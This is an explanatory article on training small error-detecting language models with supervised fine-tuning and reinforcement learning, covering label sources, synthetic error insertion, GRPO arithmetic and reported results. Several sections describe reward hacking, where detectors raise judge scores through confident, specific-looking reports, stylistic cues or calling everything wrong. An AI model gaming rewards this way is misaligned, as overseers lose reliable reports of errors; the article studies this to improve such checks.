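# Training small error detectors with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and how rewards from a judge model are gamed

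## What an error detector is and why small ones are trained

An error detector is a language model that reads a piece of work and reports whether it contains an error, where the error is, and often why it is an error. The work may be a code change, a proof, a scientific paper, or a record of what an AI agent did (an agent is a language model that carries out a task by running commands and reading the results). Developers usually train a general-purpose model in two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example error reports. The second is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own reports and is trained to write more like the ones that score well.

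*Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the task with an example from its training data, a code change in goose, an open-source project from the company Block. Goose keeps a list of extensions, and a lock ensures that only one part of the program can use the list at a time. The new code took the lock and then, for each extension, called a function that could try to take the same lock. If it did, the function would wait for the lock while its caller held the lock and waited for the function to finish, so the program would hang. The developers know that the bug was there because a later change fixed it by copying the names, releasing the lock and only then starting the loop.

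In training, the detector works in an isolated copy of the project as it stood at the faulty change, and writes a list of bugs with descriptions and proposed fixes. A grader compares that list with the known bug. A report that the loop holds the extensions lock while waiting on a call that may request the same lock is a match. A report that the loop will be slow with many extensions may be true, but it counts as a false alarm because it does not describe the known bug. For a vague report such as "Possible concurrency problem in the extension manager", the grader has to decide whether it matches, and the decision depends heavily on who or what the grader is.

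### Verdict, location, explanation, confidence

At minimum, a detector gives a verdict on whether there is an error. A few lines of code can grade the verdict by comparing it with a gold label, the answer that the grader treats as true, and the wording of the detector's report doesn't affect the grade. Gold labels come from human annotators, automated checks such as test suites, or deliberately inserted errors. A verdict carries little information, though. Random answers are right half the time on a balanced set, and a detector that flags the goose change because of a badly chosen variable name earns the same credit as one that found the deadlock.

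Asking a detector for an error's location (a line, a passage, a step in an agent's run) rules out most lucky guesses, but someone has to establish where the error is. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), people marked the first mistake in 2,518 agent runs. Two annotators working independently reached a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was. However, about 43% of the failed runs had no single decisive mistake. The grader must also decide how close a guess must be to count. GPT-5.5's hit rate on software tasks rises from 22% to 49% if guesses within three steps are accepted. The strongest of the 20 models tested in *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labelled 82% of individual steps correctly but handled the first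 error correctly in only 66% of runs.

Explanations are even harder to check, because two correct ones can have hardly a word in common. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short programs in a correct and a buggy version, and examined the explanations the models gave when they correctly rejected a program. These explanations named the right symptom in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and test set, but the right type of bug in only 38% to 75%. The symptom result is less impressive than it looks, because there are few symptom categories and "incorrect output" fits almost any bug.

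The second result has a different problem. In one example, a function should count the digits of a number, but its loop stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The model's explanation identified that condition and gave the correct one, but classified the bug as missing logic, while the gold label was a misused value. The grader, another language model (GPT-4o), marked the bug type as a mismatch, although a programmer could repair the code from the explanation.

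McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that paid human raters often disagreed about which of two critiques of a program was better. They agreed much more when they also saw a description of a known bug.

A confidence is a number attached to the verdict, say a probability of 0.8 that the code is correct. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, read it from the model's token probabilities, a token being the word or piece of a word that a language model writes at each step. They ask the model whether an answer is correct and compare the probabilities of the two possible replies:

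confidence = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Some commercial services do not reveal these probabilities. Grading them is also hard, because no single case can show that 0.8 was wrong. Code with a 0.8 probability of being correct should still turn out to be faulty one time in five, so the grader needs many cases with gold verdicts. Xie and colleagues sort the cases by confidence into ten equal bins, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error, where 0 is perfect.

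For Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), this calibration error was 0.163 at the start, 0.034 after further SFT and 0.135 after further RL. Xie and colleagues argue that RL causes overconfidence. Their results are compatible with that, because the starting model had already been trained with RL, but the further RL slightly reduced the error, which they attribute to higher accuracy.

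### From labelled errors to a trained detector

To train an error detector, developers first collect pieces of work, some with known errors and some with none, and attach gold labels. In SFT, they adjust the model's parameters so that it predicts example reports token by token. In RL, the model writes its own reports. Researchers call the model at this stage the policy, because they treat it as a probability distribution over possible outputs, and they call each complete output sampled from it a rollout. Each rollout receives a number, the reward, and training makes higher-scoring rollouts more likely. For a verdict or a location, a short program can compute the reward from the gold label. For an explanation, developers often use a judge, which is a language model, usually larger, that reads and grades the report. Another term, the KL penalty, discourages the policy from drifting away from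 a frozen earlier copy of itself. Finally, developers test the detector on work it has not seen.

The developers want a detector that finds real errors, and the reward only approximates that goal. Using a judge makes the approximation worse, because a rollout can also score well by looking like a good report, with specific claims, a confident tone and a layout that the judge tends to accept. A rise in score without a matching gain in quality is called reward hacking. A rising judge score may therefore reflect either a better detector or reward hacking until someone checks it against known errors.

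Rahman and colleagues had six large models judge 600 runs in which agents tried to resolve real software issues. Of these, 306 had failed and 294 were correct. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report for two of the models. The last column shows a hypothetical detector that flags every run.

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Flag every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs flagged | 251 | 97 | 306 |
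| Failed runs missed | 55 | 209 | 0 |
| Correct runs flagged | 161 | 50 | 294 |
| Correct runs passed | 133 | 244 | 0 |
| Precision | 61% | 66% | 51% |
| Recall | 82% | 32% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | 55% | 17% | 100% |

Precision is the share of reported errors that are real, which for GPT-5.5 is 251 out of 412. Recall is the share of real errors that the detector reports, which for GPT-5.5 is 251 out of 306. In this report, a detector's false-positive rate is the share of correct runs that it flags, which for GPT-5.5 is 161 out of 294. Researchers also use the term for judges, where it means the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts.

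F1, a common single score, combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). GPT-5.5 gets 69.9% and the imaginary detector gets 67.5%, so F1 alone is not a reliable measure of a detector. Precision also depends on how common errors are. About half of these runs had failed. If only one in ten had failed, GPT-5.5 with the same recall and false-positive rate would raise six false alarms for every real failure it caught, a precision of about 14%.

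### Why train a small model when large ones exist

Neither large model in the table is a good detector without further training: GPT-5.5 over-flags and Claude Opus 4.6 under-flags. A model's tendency to over-flag or under-flag isn't fixed, so a user can't learn it and correct for it. Rahman and colleagues found that on tasks in a computer terminal, the same Claude model caught 92% of the failed runs but also flagged about half of the correct ones. Fan and colleagues asked models to label every step of an agent's run, and the two models they examined most closely tended to label steps as correct.

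Careful prompting is an obvious remedy, but it can make the problem worse. With a plain yes-or-no question, GPT-4o rejected 43 of 164 correct programs in one of the test sets that Jin and Chen used. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, it rejected 120, while the number of buggy programs it accepted fell only from 4 to 0. Jin and Chen list the wrongful rejections as false negatives because they treat correct code as the positive class. The effect was weaker in the other models, and asking two of them for an explanation without a fix slightly reduced wrongful rejections on this set. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the newer models in the table still show the underlying bias.

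The reasons for making a detector small are mostly practical. A detector is most useful when it reads every code change or every agent run, and the agent runs that Rahman and colleagues collected from software and terminal tasks average around 30 steps and reach 200. At that volume, people will run a detector only if the cost per item is low enough. Speed also matters when a programmer is waiting. Feng and colleagues, from the companies Applied Compute and Cognition, had staff try existing large models as bug finders inside a code editor, and the ones that were good enough were too slow and too expensive. A small open model also helps with privacy, because an organisation can run it on its own machines without sending unreleased code or an unpublished paper to anyone else. The organisation then also has the token probabilities needed to compute a confidence score.

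A small model is not a competent error detector without training. Jin and Chen found that Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model with no special training, rejected 57% of the same correct programs when asked the plain question and 87% when it also had to explain its answer. Training has to make up for this, and it may do so only for errors similar to those in the training data. SWE-check, the detector that Feng's team built, equalled Claude Opus 4.6 on held-out bugs from its own data pipeline but trailed it by 0.29 in F1 on bugs from Cognition's codebase.

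Detectors described as small have from about 4 billion to about 35 billion parameters, which would have counted as large not many years ago. They are small compared with models like the 397-billion-parameter open model that Rahman and colleagues tested as a judge. Their own 4-billion-parameter detector located first mistakes better than the large models did.

### CriticGPT

The approach was developed on a much bigger model, CriticGPT, a member of the GPT-4 family that writes critiques of code. OpenAI published the work in June 2024. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that earlier models also wrote critiques, but CriticGPT was trained on a harder and more realistic task. OpenAI built it to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. Those ratings are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to predict human preferences and the policy learns to maximise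 the reward model's score, so if raters overlook a bug, training rewards the policy for writing it.

To get code with known errors, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into Python code written by ChatGPT. Contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They also tested an existing critic on the bug, which the critic was supposed to miss in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used these rankings to train the reward model. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did far worse, probably because raters agreed less with one another when they had no reference bug.

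CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. For naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. McAleese and colleagues also estimated, by what they call naive extrapolation, that an ordinary ChatGPT model would need about 30 times the pre-training compute to catch as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT. This estimate is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a smaller model.

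The drawback of CriticGPT was that it also reported bugs that did not exist. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives the example of a function that should open files only inside the directory /safedir. The function checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir", so it would also open a file in a directory called /safedir-old. CriticGPT caught this bug, but in the paper's fuller version of the example, it also complained that the function opens files only for reading, though the task had not asked for anything else.

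The two kinds of comment tend to come together. The more claims a critique made, the likelier it was to include the real bug, and models that invented more bugs also caught more. OpenAI's answer was a search at the time of use. The system generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + m × number of passages criticised

where m is a setting that the operator chooses. A higher m gives longer critiques that miss less and invent more. McAleese and colleagues could trace out the trade-off this way, but they did not know which point on it was best for training ChatGPT, since finding out would have meant a separate round of data collection for each setting. Contractors working with CriticGPT did better than any setting of the model alone: for a given level of thoroughness, their critiques contained fewer invented problems. Later work moved to small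 open models, and it mostly replaced the contractor's ranking with a stored label or a larger model's grade.

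## Collecting errors and the supervised stage

OpenAI paid people to insert bugs into code for training CriticGPT and to rank its critiques. Developers of small detectors usually look for cheaper methods. They can have people mark natural mistakes, have a model insert errors into sound work, or have a stronger model supply verdicts for the detector to copy. The choice matters because a detector learns whatever distinguishes the faulty examples from the sound ones, which may not be the errors themselves.

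### What each kind of label guarantees

A mistake that a competent person marks in real work is probably real and of a kind the detector will meet in use. The label is much weaker evidence that the rest of the work is correct, because people miss things. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) discusses collections of withdrawn papers, where the author's note often does not specify the error and the paper may contain others. If a detector finds one of the others, it is counted as a false alarm. Such collections also lean towards mistakes that somebody noticed and bothered to report.

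Finding natural mistakes can take a lot of work. In *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a manual check of 1,161 real peer reviews found 20 claims that the reviewed paper contradicted or did not support. Using later fixes to find old bugs, as with the goose deadlock, avoids some of this work.

A developer who uses a model to insert errors knows what changed and where, and can make tens of thousands of examples. But a change may not be a real error, and the model may leave traces of its editing. For *Beyond Imitation* (2026), raters read 50 contradictions that a model had inserted into papers. They found that 34% did not fit the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. A detector could score well on such data by looking for sentences that fit poorly with the text around them.

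Asking people whether inserted errors look realistic is a poor check on whether they resemble the mix of errors people actually make. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 164 of 196 model-written faulty programs for students' work, and raters found the model's errors more plausible than real ones. But about two thirds of the model's errors were faulty conditions or boundaries, while real students' errors were more varied and 28% fitted none of the named categories.

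Verdicts from a stronger model, the teacher, are cheap, apply to natural work and come with written reasons, but they can be wrong, and the student copies the teacher's mistakes. According to its model card on Hugging Face, the critic Qwen3-8B-Critic-SFT was trained on 6,447 critiques that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote while two coding agents were at work. With the critic's advice, an agent running on GLM-4.7-Flash resolved 37.6% of 500 software issues, up from 21.6%. According to the card, however, the critic's critiques are only as reliable as the teacher's. That could be a serious limit, because a student that copied the same Claude model's verdicts on Rahman and colleagues' software runs would learn to pass most of the failed ones.

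### How a pipeline inserts an error

Xi and colleagues built FLAWS as a test set, but a developer could make training data in much the same way. They took 623 papers from ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, because peer review makes it less likely that a paper already contains a serious error. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5, then each went through these steps:

1. The model lists the paper's main falsifiable claims.
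2. For each claim, it rewrites one or more passages so that a conceptual flaw undermines the claim, and explains the flaw.
3. A fresh copy of the model removes changes that openly announce an error or only bring out a limitation the paper already had.
4. Another copy removes errors that it judges too easy.
5. A program finds the original passage in the paper's source and swaps in the new one. If it finds no close match, the model has probably misquoted the paper, and the program drops the error.
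6. A further copy lists every passage that the error affects. A changed description of an algorithm's objective, for instance, may make its stated complexity wrong elsewhere. These passages and the rewritten ones become the gold location.
7. The pipeline tells yet another copy that a claim has been broken and asks it to find where. If it succeeds, the pipeline drops the error.
8. The pipeline compiles the altered paper and keeps one error per paper.

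| Errors remaining | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| After the validity check | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| After the model removes "easy" errors | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| After matching to the source text | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| After removing errors the model can find | 1,560 | 632 |
| After compiling | 1,287 | 468 |
| One per paper | 448 | 265 |

Nearly all the discarded errors fail the difficulty filters, so it is easy to insert an error but hard to make it difficult to find. The validity check removes almost nothing and lets some bad labels through. People examined 59 errors from each model and accepted 53 of Gemini's and 57 of GPT 5's. The rejected ones mostly restated assumptions or limitations.

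The filters also introduce a bias, because they keep only errors that the inserting model failed to find at least once. These errors suit a hard test. GPT 5, the best of five models, had the error among its ten guesses in 39% of papers and as its first guess in 9%. But a detector trained on them would get mostly errors that one model tends to miss, and few ordinary mistakes.

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from 80,000 worked mathematical solutions and inserts errors of types fixed in advance to create training data. Half of the inserted errors make a step inconsistent with earlier ones, a quarter make the step invalid on its own, and the rest either drift from the question or show up only in how later steps use the result. These proportions follow estimates from PRM800K, an existing collection of solutions with step-by-step labels, which should make the mix of errors more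 natural. The teacher, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, rewrites the chosen step and carries the error through the later steps.

The teacher then writes the analysis that the small model will imitate. It checks the step's logic and arithmetic, compares the step with the question and the earlier and later steps, and ends with "correct" or "incorrect". If this verdict contradicts the known label, the pipeline makes the teacher analyse the step again. This ensures the right verdict but not sound reasoning, because a teacher that missed the error the first time may produce a plausible argument for the required answer. The same risk arises whenever a model writes explanations from gold labels.

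### Whether the skill transfers to natural errors

One informal experiment on mathematical proofs gives a discouraging answer for small models. It used RL rather than SFT, but the question about the data is the same. GPT-4.1 inserted subtle mistakes into proofs from a pool of 2,000 on the website ProofWiki. Four models then learned to state a confidence from 0 to 100 that a proof was correct, with the reward

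R = 1 − |confidence − target| / 100

and −0.2 for an answer in the wrong format. The aim was calibrated confidence, but this formula does not reward it. A model that thinks a proof is 70% likely to be correct gets the highest expected reward by answering 100.

On held-out proofs with inserted mistakes, the reward rose by 23% for Qwen3 8B, 17.5% for Qwen3 30B, 13% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 10% for Llama 3.3 70B. The models also graded AI-written solutions that human experts had already marked, to problems from the 2025 US and international mathematical olympiads. On the US problems, o4-mini's average distance from the experts' total fell by 46%, to 5.9 points out of 42. Qwen3 30B improved by 1.8%, and the other two open models also barely changed. On the international problems, o4-mini again beat its untrained version, and the open models gained little.

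The open models learned to detect GPT-4.1's inserted mistakes without becoming much better at grading natural ones. They trained for only 55 steps, so longer training might have changed this result, which also rests on competitions with only six problems each. But 55 steps were enough to raise the score on inserted mistakes, and a developer who looked only at that score would have thought the training had worked.

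HalluPeer is more encouraging. Lin and colleagues had a model insert unsupported claims into human-written reviews, then trained detectors on the resulting data with SFT. A 3-billion-parameter detector reached an F1 of 0.84 on whole reviews, against 0.68 for GPT-5.2 without fine-tuning. GPT-5.2 caught slightly more of the faulty reviews but flagged so many sound ones that its precision was only 0.55.

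To check whether their detectors had learned one model's habits, Lin and colleagues tested them on errors inserted by two models that weren't used to make the training data. F1 shifted by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, so the detectors weren't relying on those habits. They could still have relied on the cruder cue of whether a model wrote the sentence at all, because in all these test sets a model wrote the faulty sentences and people wrote the sound ones.

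The 20 natural errors are a better test because people wrote those reviews. A 32-billion-parameter detector, trained only on inserted errors, found all 20, but its false-positive rate was 22.1%. That is roughly 250 false alarms, so only about 7% of its flags were real. This is good evidence that some skill transfers to natural errors, but the detector would need a much lower false-positive rate to be useful on its own.

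Natural errors can also be harder to find than synthetic ones. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored an F1 of only 10.6% at finding the wrong sentence in 147 cases from real newspaper corrections, far below its score on synthetic errors. Some of the newspaper errors take background knowledge to find. GPT-5.4 had no special training on the synthetic set, so the gap cannot come from having learned to spot traces of how those errors were made.

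### The SFT loss

For a piece of work x and an example report y, SFT minimises the loss

L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the report. Suppose the report has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. Their product is 0.1, so the loss is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. Raising any of these probabilities lowers it.

The tokens of x affect the predictions but have no terms of their own in the sum. Developers call this masking the prompt. An agent's run may be thousands of tokens long and the report only a few dozen, so without masking, most of the training would go into predicting the run. The model would also learn to write the errors the run contains. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea inside a worked solution. The inserted wrong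 step is part of the model's input, but the loss covers only the recognition of the mistake and the correction.

The loss weights every token in the report equally. In a 200-token report, the verdict may be one token and the line number another, so much of the drop in loss can come from learning the wording. A detector therefore learns the format early, which matters because a program must be able to extract the verdict.

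SFT can also teach a checking routine. Zhang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter detector scored 72.3 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution. The score fell to 61.1 when they removed the model's verdicts on earlier steps from its input, and to 62.9 when they instead left out the check of the step's own validity.

Third, this stage gives the model a starting rate of real detections. If the model never finds an error, RL has no good rollouts to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues report that RL without SFT failed to converge, though they give no figures. After SFT, RL raised the detector's score from 72.3 to 74.3 on ProcessBench and from 72.9 to 73.9 on another test, PRMBench. The detector had most of its final performance before RL began, but Zhang and colleagues give no score for the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, so it is unclear how much of that performance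 came from SFT.

### How far SFT alone goes

LangChain's *Building a 100x Cheaper Trace Judge with Fireworks* (2026) is a vendor's account of a detector that reads conversations between users and AI agents. LangChain sells tools for monitoring agents, and Fireworks provided the training service. The detector looks for "perceived errors", which are signs that the user thinks the assistant made a mistake, whether or not it did. A panel of models labelled each conversation. If they disagreed, a second panel tried to settle the label, and people labelled only the cases still in dispute.

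LangChain trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on 707 conversations from chat-langchain, a question-answering assistant, and also tested it on Fleet, a tool for building agents. The counts of correct verdicts below are calculated from LangChain's reported accuracies. The first row is an estimated score for a detector that never flags anything, based on the share of perceived errors in each full dataset.

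| | chat-langchain (178 conversations) | Fleet (184 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Never flag | 135 | 151 |
| Qwen before training | 161 | 153 |
| Qwen trained on chat-langchain | 171 | 167 |
| Claude Opus | 163 | 166 |
| GPT-5.5 | 176 | 164 |

Training clearly improved the model on both sets, and the gain on Fleet is more impressive because the model had seen no Fleet data. The evidence that it beats larger models is weaker. LangChain writes that its model outperforms GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 is ahead on chat-langchain, and on Fleet the trained model beats Claude Opus by a single conversation. LangChain does not report precision or recall. It also does not name the models on the labelling panels, so a high score may partly reflect agreement with those models.

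In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller detector on much more data. They took successful agent runs, introduced an error at one step, and had a language model continue each run from there. Some of the resulting runs fail, some waste steps, and some carry on after the task has become impossible or is already done. The dataset has 63,484 runs, half of which have no errors. In a sample of 500, human reviewers agreed with the labelled error type in 96.2% of cases and with the labelled location in 94.5%.

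SFT raised the F1 of Qwen3-4B from 70.4% to 81.8%. After training, the model named the exact step and gave a roughly matching description of the error in 53.8% of cases, up from 5.5%. Liu and colleagues added the description requirement because models had reached about 71.5% on step numbers alone, often without identifying the error. The pipeline favours steps in the middle of a run, which may have made the step number easier to guess.

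They also trained a version of the detector on data that left out tasks set in simulated physical environments, then tested it on those tasks. It detected errors about as well as the fully trained detector (an F1 of 83.1% against 83.8%) but located them less well (38.3% against 52.5%). Detecting errors seems to carry over to new kinds of tasks more easily than locating them.

All of TrajAD's test errors come from the same pipeline as its training errors. In each faulty run, a language model has rewritten everything from the faulty step onwards, while the correct runs are unaltered, so a change in style may reveal the step that the detector has to find. Training probably made the 4-billion-parameter detector better at finding errors, but we can't tell from these numbers how much it improved on natural failures.

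*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* includes a direct test for reliance on style. The judge, based on Qwen 3.6-27B, rates critiques of arguments in fields without an answer key, such as philosophy and AI safety strategy. It was trained on a dataset called LMCA, which has 1,461 critiques of 560 texts, according to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the critiques, so the judge largely learns one expert's standards. Other experts would not fully agree with those standards, and the research group Epoch AI gives an estimated ceiling of about 0.85 for the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts'.

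The judge gives its rating as a single digit from 0 to 9. The training target is a bell curve over the ten digits, centred on the expert's rating, so a small error is penalized less than a large one. On held-out critiques, training closed about half the gap in ranking error between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8.

Most of the improvement was on bad critiques. Among critiques that the expert considered nearly worthless, the untrained model scored 29% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones at 0.9 or higher out of 1. After training, it scored none of them that high. It may have learned to spot flaws in the arguments, or only to give lower scores to critiques that read like a model's writing.

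The experimenters tested the judge on reworded critiques and on Mandarin translations. The improvement held on the reworded critiques. In Mandarin, the trained judge did worse than the untrained one on two of the five ways of splitting the data. On the one split where they trained for longer, errors fell much further in both languages, so the weak Mandarin results may be partly due to stopping training too early. The tests make it unlikely that the judge had merely memorised wording, though it could still depend on cues that remain after paraphrasing, such as a confident tone.

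### What imitation cannot teach

Wu and colleagues tested whether SFT on inserted errors teaches a model to notice its own errors. They trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the worked solutions contained wrong steps, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. Wu and colleagues collected the models' own wrong steps from copies trained only on correct solutions.

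On Sudoku, the Qwen model recognised 94% of the inserted errors but only 8% of the natural ones. For Gemma on multiplication, the figures were 83% and 20%. The best result on natural errors was Qwen's on multiplication, where it recognised 78% but corrected only 40%. When it failed to correct one, it often repeated the same wrong step.

Wu and colleagues had checked whether an unrealistic mix of errors was to blame. On multiplication, at least 95% of the natural errors appeared, token for token, among 10,000 samples from their error generator. They conclude that the context of an error matters. An inserted error can fall on a step the model would have got right, which makes it easier to spot. A natural error falls on a step the model got wrong, and the model tends to miss it on a second reading too.

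SFT gives a detector no practice with its own false alarms or missed bugs. In training, the model always continues from the teacher's words, so it never has to continue from its own mistaken claim that a lock is missing. The loss also doesn't depend on whether the reports the model would write itself are true.

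## What the reinforcement learning stage does

RL lets a detector learn from its own mistakes, which SFT does not. The usual method for small detectors is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several reports on the same input and compares each report's reward with the group's average.

### One training step

Take the goose code change again. The policy writes eight reports on it, and the grader gives a report 1 if it describes the known deadlock and 0 if it does not. Suppose that only one report does. The mean reward is 0.125. The standard deviation is 0.354, using the usual formula for a sample, which divides by seven instead of eight. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage:

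advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The successful report gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.354, or about 2.47, and the other seven get about −0.35 each. If q is the share of the eight reports that the grader accepts, then

advantage of an accepted report = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

advantage of a rejected report = −√(7q / (8(1 − q)))

| Reports accepted | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
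|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

Rare outcomes get the largest advantages. This helps when the policy finds a bug it usually misses, but it also reinforces a bad report just as strongly when the grader accepts it by mistake.

Some implementations divide by eight instead of seven when calculating the standard deviation, which gives a lone success 2.65 instead of 2.47. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, trained models to check mathematical solutions and left out the standard deviation. Without it, a lone success gets 0.875 and each of six successes gets 0.25. Some developers use rewards of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. This makes no difference with the full formula, because subtracting the mean removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the change of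 scale.

Training then makes the tokens of reports with positive advantages more likely and those of the others less likely. The eight reports come from the policy as it was before the update, so they become a worse guide the further the policy moves. GRPO therefore clips the update. For each token, it maximises the smaller of two quantities:

ρ × A and clip(ρ) × A

Here A is the report's advantage, and ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the report. The clip function limits ρ to a fixed range. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a range from 0.8 to 1.28. If a token's original probability was 0.10, raising it above 0.128 brings no further gain in an accepted report, and lowering it below 0.08 brings no further gain in a rejected one. Kang and colleagues also tried a single ratio for the whole output instead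 of one per token, and the policy ended up worse than before RL. The full objective usually also includes the KL penalty.

All the tokens in a report get the same advantage. If a report reaches the right verdict through bad reasoning, the update makes the bad reasoning more likely too, unless other reports in the group counteract it.

### Why SFT comes first

If all eight reports get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the group teaches the policy nothing. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Less, Evolve More*, discard such groups, and so do Kang and colleagues. If each report succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

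1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

If the policy finds a bug 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups are useful. That share rises to 57% for a bug it finds 10% of the time, and to over 99% for one it finds half the time. So even a weak SFT stage can make RL much more efficient if it gets the policy to sometimes find bugs that it almost never found before. The formula is symmetrical, so bugs that the policy finds 99% of the time are as uninformative as those it finds 1% of the time.

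A program also has to be able to read the reports, or they all fail. The untrained models in *Critique to Verify* often repeated their instructions or the solution instead of criticising it. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) skipped SFT in one attempt, and their model produced malformed answers, such as ones that repeated the same verdict tag several times.

Kang and colleagues tested the effects of learning format and content separately. Their 8-billion-parameter model answers multiple-choice questions about mock politeness (polite wording that hides an attack) in a Chinese television drama. GRPO without SFT barely changed its accuracy. They then fine-tuned one copy on an expert's reasoning, written as prose that the grading program could not parse. The program could not read about 95% of this copy's outputs, and in 51% of its groups every output received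 the same reward. After GRPO, it scored 5.6% in one run and 25.0% in another. They fine-tuned a second copy on the output format, with placeholders instead of reasoning. It scored about 56% after SFT, and GRPO added about 3 points.

Mixed groups can also train a detector to favour the more common label. Suppose a detector calls half of all solutions wrong at random. GRPO pushes it towards answering "wrong" on wrong solutions and "right" on right ones. If three quarters of the training solutions are wrong, it is pushed towards "wrong" three times as often. It can then raise its average reward from 0.5 to 0.75 by calling everything wrong, without getting better at detection. This happened in *Critique to Verify* when about 75% of the examples were negative, and a balanced set fixed it. The reward came from gold labels, so the problem can occur even when the reward is exact.

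### What RL adds to SFT

Bai and colleagues trained critics that read a proposed change to a machine-learning program and predict whether it will improve the results. The gold label comes from running the changed program. The detector in *SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026) reads a coding agent's run and decides whether the agent resolved the software issue. Unit tests provide the gold label. Critic-4B, from the study of tables, looks for places where a model's answer cites the wrong cell or leaves out a necessary row.

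| Detector | Untrained | After SFT | After RL | SFT examples | RL examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea critic, 9B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 66.7% | about 11,000 | about 15,500 more |
| Idea critic, 35B | 49.9% | 65.4% | 68.5% | about 11,000 | about 15,500 more |
| SWE-Critix, 30B | 57% | 66% | 78% | 10,390 | about 109,000 more |
| Critic-4B | 69.5% | not reported | 78.2% | 2,000 | 5,712 |
| Mock-politeness model, 8B | 36.5% | 62.0% | 66.7% | 338 | same annotations |

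The scores are accuracies, except for Critic-4B, where they are F1.

The idea critics' gain from SFT is less impressive when compared with a simple baseline. About 58% of the changes in the pool from which Bai and colleagues drew their test set were improvements, so a critic that always predicted an improvement would score roughly 58%. The 9B critic beat that by about 4 points after SFT and about 8 after GRPO. Only a third of the GRPO examples were improvements, so GRPO probably did not help by teaching the critic to predict improvement more often.

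The same RL stage can also make a critic less accurate. These critics had to compare the old and new programs on a fixed list of criteria before giving a verdict. When Bai and colleagues let the 9B model reason freely instead, it did almost as well after SFT, at 61.0%, but GRPO then reduced its accuracy to 49.1%. Its analyses became shorter and relied on superficial shortcuts. No judge model was involved, because the reward depended only on whether the verdict matched the gold label.

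SWE-Critix shows more clearly what changed. About 66% of the test runs had succeeded, so the model after SFT was no more accurate than a detector that passes every run, though it behaved quite differently. The percentages below are calculated from Hu and Chong's reported counts.

| | Untrained | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs flagged | 0.3% | 62% | 64% |
| Successful runs flagged | 0.1% or less | 33% | 15% |
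| Precision of the flags | 75% | 49% | 69% |

The untrained model passed nearly every run, and 9.6% of its answers were unreadable. After SFT, it flagged failures but also flagged a third of the successful runs. RL, which trained the detector on its own reports, then more than halved these false alarms and caught slightly more failures. The improvement was uneven across the three sources of test runs. On R2E-Gym, accuracy rose from 52% to 62%, still below the 68% that a detector would get by passing every run.

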